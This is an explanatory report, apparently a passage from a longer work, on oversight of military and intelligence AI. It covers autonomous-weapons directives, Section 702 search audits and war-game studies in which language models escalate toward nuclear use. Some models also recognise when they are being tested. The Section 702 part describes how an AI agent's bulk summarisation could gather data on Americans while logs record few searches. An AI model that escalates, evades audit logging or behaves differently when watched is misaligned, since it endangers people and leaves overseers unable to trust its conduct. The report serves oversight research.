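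The service that owns the weapon makes the initial decision about whether that difference is substantial. A working group of officials from across the department can advise, but only if the service asks. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, because a fault found in combat may need correcting within days. Testers could not repeat 3,000 looks at real trucks in that time, so they would have to rely on simulations, which may share the software's blind spots.

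### When a language model only recommends

Suppose a language model at headquarters reads intelligence reports and proposes six trucks as targets, an officer approves them, and a munition flies to each one. The munitions are semi-autonomous because an operator selected their targets. The model seems to fall outside the directive if it is software separate from any weapon system. The Maven Smart System's recommendation of the school in Minab would not require the senior review for the same reason.

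This result looks odd because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which is what the model did. If the officer spent 20 seconds on each truck, they did little more than approve the model's choices. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's testing rules would then apply to it, but officials would have to decide how to distinguish a weapon from an ordinary intelligence database.

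The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces a project to use AI in battle management and targeting. If such software passed targets straight to a weapon, no operator would have selected them, and the software and weapon together would be autonomous.

### Lawyers and testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group took its name from this article.) The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon rules require similar reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, these reviews cover modifications as well as purchases and must address the law of war.

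Such a review can reject a weapon that nobody could aim at a specific target. It is less useful for a weapon that is lawful in a desert but reckless in a city, because the lawyers cannot foresee every use. The lawyers also depend on testers to measure error rates, such as how often the imagined munition confuses a radar truck with a crane. Neither the treaty nor the directive requires governments to publish the conclusions of these reviews.

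The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the nearest thing the Pentagon has to an independent tester. Congress created the office in 1983 to check the services' own tests, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. For autonomous weapons, the office approves the test plans of major programmes, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards, and sets rules for collecting data after fielding. It may never review a cheap drone, which must still go through realistic tests, but the service that wants the drone can run them.

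In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He said the change would save more than $300 million a year and remove work that was redundant or not required by statute. No statute requires the office's specific duties on autonomous weapons, which come from the directive. It is unclear from the staffing figures which tests the office has dropped, but half the staff cannot examine as many weapons in the same depth, and the Pentagon wants to field far more of them.

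NSPM-11 does call for standard methods of testing AI for national security, which could help the remaining staff. It assigns this work to the director of national intelligence and to the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency. White House officials review the methods before publication.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command would have "service-like authorities", which would let it do much of what the Army or Navy does to equip itself. Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that adapts quickly, and promised to "fuse procurement with operations".

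The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, issued a one-page memorandum on November 30. It sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating, and earlier deadlines for creating robotics careers, consulting Congress and nominating a commander. If Congress does not pass the required law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. None of the milestones that Vincent reports concerns weapons reviews, testing or outside oversight. An earlier memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, gives a new drone manager "oversight" only in the sense of directing programmes and their funding.

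Directive 3000.09 already binds every combatant command, and a one-page schedule cannot cancel it. But the directive makes the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. The new command is not on that list, so the Pentagon needs to add it if the command is going to develop and buy weapons.

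*Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth has also suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Combat exposes faults that a test range misses, and soldiers who can send a drone back to its engineers overnight may get a safer one. But the directive's definition of fielding excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments", so a commander could describe a first attack on a real enemy as an experiment and argue that the second review was not yet due. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command's purpose was to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". His claim goes further than the published plans, but one organisation would buy, test and use the weapons. A bill in Congress would give a similar command special testing authorities, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The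 Pentagon's New Drone Czar*.

### The decision in Geneva

The directive binds only the United States, and a secretary can rewrite it. Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing such rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the result will be legally binding.

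The United States had proposed working more slowly, over five years, towards a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules and long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. But more than 120 states have called for a treaty. Many of them, including Austria, favour banning autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or use lawfully, and restricting the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

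The expert group already had a working draft. Its 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the word American officials prefer, with "control", the word supporters of a treaty want. The draft's practical measures include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. An American planner who followed Directive 3000.09 carefully would already be setting limits of time and place, so the dispute with Washington is more about whether other states may hold the United States to such limits than about whether a careful commander would set them.

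The difference could be larger for Russia. A rule limiting targets and area, if Russia accepted and obeyed it, would restrict a drone sent to search a city for gas tanks. The draft would do less to restrict software like Lavender or Maven, because it describes autonomous weapons as systems that both find and attack a target without human intervention. A language model that recommends targets to an officer falls outside that description, much as it falls outside the American directive.

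The convention works by consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding text after the two years of drafting. States that want a treaty could instead negotiate one among themselves, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have not joined either ban.

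## Rules for AI in intelligence agencies and the audits of Section 702 searches

From October 2024 to June 2026, the United States had separate rules for AI models that read intercepted messages or draw up lists of suspects. Neither the American weapons directive nor the UN draft covers these uses. President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, told agencies to use AI and to develop safeguards for it. The safeguards appeared in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied to AI in national security systems, roughly those used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

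### The 2024 framework

The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained staff responsible for the estimate. An intelligence report based only on AI output had to carry a warning, and a human had to remain "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

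Several of these bans were narrow. An agency that profiled protest organisers could say it was also interested in their phone calls abroad, so it was not tracking them "solely" for protesting. The bans also applied only to uses with a forbidden "intent or purpose", which is seldom clear from a log of prompts. The surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract has the same weakness.

Agencies could use AI for "high-impact" purposes if they took precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, safety or civil rights, among other things. The framework presumed that a use was high-impact if the software classified people as suspected terrorists to inform decisions affecting their safety or liberty. An American version of Lavender would therefore probably have counted as high-impact, even though it would fall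 outside the weapons directive.

Before using such software, an agency had to write a risk assessment. The assessment had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, describe how the system might fail and evaluate the quality of the data. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions and train staff not to rely on it too much. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system "to the extent practicable", but that person could be the agency's own chief AI officer.

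The chief AI officer could waive any of these precautions for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. One ground for a waiver was that the precaution would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, but the yearly public report gave only the number of waivers. Agencies also sent the national security adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact uses. Agency privacy officers had to report on their oversight of AI at least once a year, publicly where secrecy allowed.

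An inventory of uses shows much less than a log of requests. A single entry, such as "summarising intercepted messages", might cover both a question about ships near a port and four hundred questions about one person. NSM-25, in the text published by The American Presidency Project, describes an expected shift from specialised tools to shared, multi-purpose AI for many jobs, which would make each inventory entry even less informative.

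### What remains in force

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in a memorandum called NSPM-11. The framework was almost certainly part of that guidance, since it was written to fulfil a section of NSM-25. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI.

NSPM-11 gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until September 3 to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. It is unclear whether they have done so. The policy must include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require risk management for high-impact AI and a chief AI officer in each agency, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws and policies. Parts of the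 framework could therefore return. NSPM-11 also set the same deadline for a classified annex.

In the meantime, the White House memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or for unauthorised or illegal surveillance, or to give AI an ideological slant. The ban on illegal surveillance adds little, since it was already illegal. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. It is hard to say how much protection was lost with the framework, because the inventories that might have shown whether agencies followed it were sent to the White House but not published.

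NSPM-11 is stricter with suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An American agency that followed this rule would be protected from the kind of shutdown Microsoft imposed on Unit 8200. Any restriction on such a system would then have to come from inside the government or from the courts, which still apply the Constitution and surveillance laws that predate today's AI.

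### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI that governments or companies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A police force that uses face recognition has to comply with the act, but an intelligence service using the same program for national security does not. If the service lets the police use the program in ordinary criminal cases, the act applies.

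The main argument for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Union had little authority to regulate it. The act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A practical argument is that technical files and inspections designed for commercial products could reveal what an intelligence service can detect. Intelligence services also have their own overseers, such as parliamentary committees and special courts.

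The strength of this argument depends on those overseers, whose powers differ greatly between countries. Secrecy is a good reason to use inspectors with security clearances and to keep their reports classified, but it does not require leaving the services without rules on AI. The American framework imposed such rules on intelligence agencies without making them publish their inventories, but it was weak because a new president could cancel it with one sentence.

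### A database with a long record

The best-measured attempt to restrict an intelligence system concerns the FBI's searches of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The system is a database rather than an AI model, and it returns stored messages without interpreting them or recommending anything. Its record is still informative because, as with a model on a classified network, many cleared users can ask about anyone and the rules have to limit whom they ask about. No military AI model has a comparable public record of how often users asked and how often they broke the rules.

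Section 702 lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. There are hundreds of thousands of targets each year, according to Michigan Public (2026). When an American writes to one of them, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center can then search the unprocessed messages. The FBI can search material from only about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to its open national security investigations.

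The fullest recent account is the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. By April 2026, the board had only one member and lacked a quorum. Its staff wrote the report, without a vote by a full board.

### How the rules work

The agencies define a search, or "query", as the use of one or more terms to retrieve unprocessed Section 702 information. If a term, such as a name or an email address, is likely to identify a specific American, stricter rules apply. ("American" here includes permanent residents and American companies.)

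Anyone making a Section 702 search must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid bringing up unrelated material. If a foreign hacker has been writing to an engineer at an American power company, an FBI analyst has grounds to search for the engineer's address. The analyst would not have grounds to search for the names of everyone arrested at a protest just in case a foreign government was behind it.

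The law requires each agency to record every search term that identifies an American. Lawfare describes a 2018 court dispute in which the government declined to make the FBI document its searches about Americans, arguing that this would hinder operations. The government offered instead to have FBI lawyers approve large batches of searches before anyone read the results.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the procedures every year and appoints outside lawyers to argue against the government where necessary. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that the court must approve the procedures if they comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Otherwise, the court orders the government to correct them. In February 2025, it found that parts of the procedures for a new collection on drug trafficking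 were unlawful.

The court relies heavily on the Justice Department for evidence of what users do. The department's lawyers used to examine searches from a sample of FBI offices, usually 20 to 30, over short periods. The results could be misleading. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29 percent of the sampled searches broke the rules, but the rate would have been 1.61 percent without the errors of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

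### What the FBI changed

By 2021 the surveillance court had found serious problems with the FBI's searches. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance laws, told Congress that agencies had made baseless searches for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress (Goitein 2026).

One cause was the default setting in the FBI's search system. Staff often search several databases at once, and the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out, so many searched it without meaning to. In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed the default so that staff had to opt in. Searches about Americans fell 93 percent, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. Some of that drop may have had other causes, since a single batch can contain thousands of names. But the new default did not require anyone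 to detect or punish violations.

The FBI then added written justifications, prior approval and annual training, and Congress put these requirements into law in April 2024. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every search about an American in advance, and batch and sensitive searches also need prior approval. An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each review the search afterwards. The department must audit all of these searches within 180 days instead of taking a sample.

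| Year | FBI searches about Americans | Searches about Americans by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | Not given in the 2026 report |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 or 3,775 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. The 2021 figure is the sum of the two half-years and appears to count individual searches. The later figures count distinct search terms, so the drop between 2021 and 2022 is approximate. For the other agencies, PCLOB gives one 2023 number in its text and another in its chart, and it counts only the NSA's searches of message contents.

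PCLOB's staff emphasise that the FBI's total fell by 87 percent between 2023 and 2025, but it rose by a third in 2025. "Sensitive" searches, which involve political, media or religious figures and organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These searches may all have been justified, but an overseer should ask about the increase.

In the first year under the 2024 law, 98.66 percent of the FBI's searches about Americans followed all the rules, and 99.3 percent met the basic standard for a search. At roughly 6,000 searches a year, the remaining 1.34 percent amounts to about 80 violations. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting widespread improper searches, as it had a few years earlier.

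The PCLOB report also considers whether the FBI now searches too little. Justice Department officials suggested that long forms, repeated audits and fear of discipline were discouraging useful searches, though neither the department nor the FBI had studied this systematically. The department had also heard that some staff were reading through the messages instead of searching them. If so, the number of searches would fall while staff read as many Americans' messages as before, or more.

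Congress gets much of this information late. A joint assessment covering June to November 2024, for example, came out in February 2026, two months before the law was due to expire. According to CyberScoop, the 2024 law made 56 changes to Section 702, and its supporters and critics disagreed about what the numbers showed.

### The filter that did not count as a search

The compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as being about Americans. For a time, the FBI left out searches made with a tool called the Advanced Filter Function. After an ordinary search, users could open a menu or search bar to see the communications of people in contact with a foreign target, as Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had. The Justice Department decided that each selection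 was a new search of the raw data, and the FBI switched the tool off.

Suppose an analyst retrieves 4,000 messages to and from a foreign official, then uses the filter to select an American professor and gets 12. PCLOB's staff think the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the original search had usually retrieved the same messages. Even so, the analyst might never have read those 12 without the filter. The filter let the analyst pick out one American's correspondence without the written reason and approval required to search for the professor's name.

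The audits cover the searches that the FBI recorded, but they can't show how many others its staff made or whether those were justified. The Brennan Center argues that the reported improvement in compliance "cannot be taken at face value" because nobody audited those other searches.

The problem seems to have outlasted that tool. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to the filters agencies use on raw data, according to The American Prospect (2026), citing The New York Times. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), citing a WIRED report, says the filters let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires. The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, says that the NSA and CIA used similar tools and that the Justice Department seemed to have accepted the FBI's newer one. The Justice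 Department is appealing the court's limits, according to The Western Journal, citing The New York Times.

The government was supposed to declassify the ruling within 180 days, by September 13. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the deadline had passed, and *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) reported that the ruling was still secret on October 29. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. The court had acted as an independent check, but Congress had to debate the law without a public version of the court's findings.

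### The law after April 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then, on April 30, by another 45 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). Congress then let the law lapse at the end of June 12.

Collection under Section 702 continued after the repeal because court authorisations issued beforehand remain valid until they expire in March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court keeps its oversight until then. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

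Courts also disagree about whether searching the database for information about an American requires a warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, a federal district court in New York held that it does, even if the agencies collected the messages lawfully. The surveillance court has rejected that argument, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. If the New York court is right, the definition of a search determines both when an agency needs a judge's permission and what it has to log.

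### When an AI agent reads the messages

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps and chooses which searches to run and which documents to open. Suppose an FBI analyst asks one to find out who in the United States is helping a foreign company obtain restricted parts. The agent reads the company's messages, finds the name of an engineer in Ohio and searches for that name.

This is clearly a search about an American under the existing definition, because the AI agent used a name to retrieve data. It is less clear who conducted the search. The rules require that person to have specific facts that justify it, but the analyst had never heard of the engineer. The agent had a reason for choosing the name, but the FBI's penalties, such as lower bonuses for the heads of field offices with poor compliance, only work on people.

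The agent could stop when it finds the name, show the analyst the message that led to it, and wait until the analyst has written a justification and a supervisor or lawyer has approved it. The analyst would then have seen the evidence and be responsible for the search. This would slow the agent down considerably, and an agency in a hurry would be tempted to approve whole lists at once.

The agent could also gather information about Americans without searching for them. It might open all 4,000 messages of one foreign target and write a paragraph about every American who appears in them. The log could then record one search, for the foreigner's address, and none about an American, even though the analyst had received the equivalent of dozens of searches about Americans. The old definition of a search works partly because people read too slowly to do this. At one minute per message, a person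 would need 67 hours, and few analysts would try.

The filter dispute is the closest precedent. If press accounts are accurate, the surveillance court judged the filters by what they did, even though the agencies regarded them as sorting. The same reasoning would probably cover an AI agent that sorts a target's correspondence by the American involved. But the ruling is secret and under appeal, so outsiders cannot tell how far it extends.

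A rule for agents could treat any output organised around an identifiable American as a search about that person, whatever search terms the agent used. The log would need to list the messages the agent opened and the people it summarised. It would also have to cover later questions about the summaries. Once the agent has saved a paragraph about the engineer in another system, a colleague can look it up there without searching the Section 702 database, so the current definition of a search may not apply.

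Such a rule would cover far more searches than auditors can now review. If analysts gave agents 1,000 tasks a week and each task produced summaries of 40 Americans, the FBI would have about two million searches a year to review. The department's lawyers could not examine each one and would have to return to sampling.

Written justifications would also become less useful. They currently deter casual searches partly because they are tedious to write, but an AI agent can produce a convincing one in seconds. A well-written justification would no longer show that anyone had thought about the search, so a reviewer would need to see the original message that led to it.

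## Testing language models before they are fielded: the war-game experiments

If AI agents can search faster than auditors can review, an agency has to settle more questions before it puts a model into use. Tests at that stage help only if the model later behaves as it did in the test. Researchers have mostly used war games to find out how a model might advise officials in an international crisis. In these exercises, players act as governments or commanders and deal with the results of their decisions. Language models have played many of these games since 2024, and their behaviour has varied greatly with the design of the game.

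### Early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Most escalated, even when the simulation began without a conflict. The countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons.

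A war game played only by models cannot show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national-security experts in 48 teams and three OpenAI models simulating such teams responded to the same fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also the most likely of the three models to fire on Chinese vessels, so the number of matching actions is a poor guide to safety. The models also did not respond sensibly to instructions. GPT-3.5 fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Describing all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

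### Payne's nuclear crises

Those models are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the newer experiment that drew the most alarming headlines. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself.

In every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, described only in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an "accident" would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the model whose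 action was replaced was told about the accident.

| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95 percent of the games. Payne describes this as nuclear use, but the figure may be too high. The threshold appears to cover every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two threats to destroy cities. A side that made such a threat but never fired would still have crossed it.

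Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because accidents escalated its choices, which were a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. (Some of Payne's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but he makes clear in the main text that it was not.) In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest option they chose was a return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times.

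GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with and without a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six of them. A tester who had run only the scenarios without a deadline would have called it cautious. Payne concludes that time pressure overcame restraint learned in training. That is plausible, but the scenarios with deadlines also had more extreme stories. In one, the prompt included a warning that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, along with the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

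### One model, three tests

GPT-5.2 also took part in two other experiments published in 2026. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against one without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt stated that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians.

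In the third experiment, researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options for each scenario. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

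| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Make one move, with launching certain to win | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

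The rows count different things, and Payne's may include threats. A long game also offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even allowing for these differences, no one could tell from this table how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike, because the answer depends on what the tester asks.

In the benchmark, the models recommended threats much more often than use. The share of escalation answers recommending either ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent. An average aggressiveness score would hide both results.

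### How much the wording matters

Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different. The researchers had kept some randomness in the models' word selection. Removing it would make the answers repeat more often, but it would also hide how close a model had come to recommending something else.

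The share of nuclear threats and nuclear use also varied by country. Averaged across the models, it was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. This difference may reflect real states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and GLM and 8 for DeepSeek, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

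Touchent found a larger effect from language. In a version of the game where its side was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent also kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of those runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese, so poor translation cannot explain the whole difference. The instruction to write out its reasoning in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, although it contained nothing about war. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so switching to Japanese is not a general safeguard.

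More recent models are also sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and a framing based on norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in this study includes hostile rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result does not show that the models became more willing to attack.

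### Do the games cause the escalation?

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so a player who made concessions while the other side fought would lose territory. This rule may be enough to explain why no model ever chose to make a concession.

League and Dawson (2026), two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found direct evidence for this objection. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which models set their own aims and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its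 own terms. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version and do not claim that their results are conclusive. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes simulations that usually ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining, and in which any nuclear use was limited.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. If the texts are responsible, a developer would have to retrain the model, whereas a staff could reduce the danger by changing the model's instructions if the objective is responsible.

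The results are relevant despite the objection about rules, because a headquarters also gives its software objectives and deadlines. Military staff are trying to win, so a model that becomes dangerous when told to win is a poor adviser for them. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which had no points or territory, models still threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of their escalation answers.

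Another objection is that models may respond differently when they can recognize a scenario as a game. Several of the models that Touchent tested, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and took part only after Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions had real consequences and never mentioned a simulation. Most of the models still escalated, though a country named after a colour may have revealed that the scenario was simulated. Human experts also know when they are in a war game, and League and Dawson think that games make people more willing to act than they would be in reality.

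A model that knows it is being tested could also behave better than it would in the field, in which case good results would overstate its safety. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the model more often shows signs of recognising that it is in a test.

Nobody involved in these studies proposes to let a model launch nuclear weapons. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) and Payne both rule it out, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the decision. But a model can influence the decision without making it. On a Lawfare podcast, a speaker described the argument that AI could give a president a list of possible courses of action when there is almost no time to think. The speaker was worried because people had stopped several Cold War false alarms by stepping back from the output of automated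 systems. Slovic and Lin's *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) similarly warns that AI could speed up a crisis, overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

If a model leaves every concession off its list of options, it narrows the president's choices before the president sees them. How much this would change leaders' decisions is unknown, because none of these experiments had a human decide after reading a model's advice. The studies of automation bias did have people respond to advice, but that advice was about identifying aircraft.

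### What the results can tell a commander

A war game can reveal that a model has a dangerous tendency under certain conditions, which a staff can then act on. If a model becomes much more aggressive as a deadline approaches, its administrators can block it from crisis planning. If its answers change from run to run, the software can run each question five times and show the officer all the answers. Panda and Reddie object that games between models reveal nothing about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use such games to predict what a foreign government will do, but testers deciding whether to field a model are trying to learn how the model itself behaves.

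The results cannot provide an error rate for a real operation. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the models' advice with, since experts disagree about such crises. The rate of nuclear recommendations is not an error rate, and it depends on the mix of questions. Going by the benchmark's averages, a staff that asked only about American options would get nuclear recommendations about 10 percent of the time. If half its questions were about what North Korea should do, the figure would be about 21 percent.

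Small samples add to the problem. Claude never chose all-out war in 14 appearances in Payne's games, but a model with a one-in-five chance of choosing it in each game would still have a 4 percent chance of never choosing it in 14 independent games. More games would narrow that uncertainty but wouldn't make the scenario more realistic, so a more precise result could still be wrong. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

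Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that war games are useful as stress tests that expose failures, but that a war game using language models should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for crisis advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no existing method can verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

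### Why a missile is easier to certify

Engineers can specify a missile's range, its targets and the weather it must fly in, then fire enough missiles to estimate how often they fail. Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons also concerned a task that testers could define. Testers cannot define the task in this way when a model advises a commander or answers whatever staff type into a chat window.

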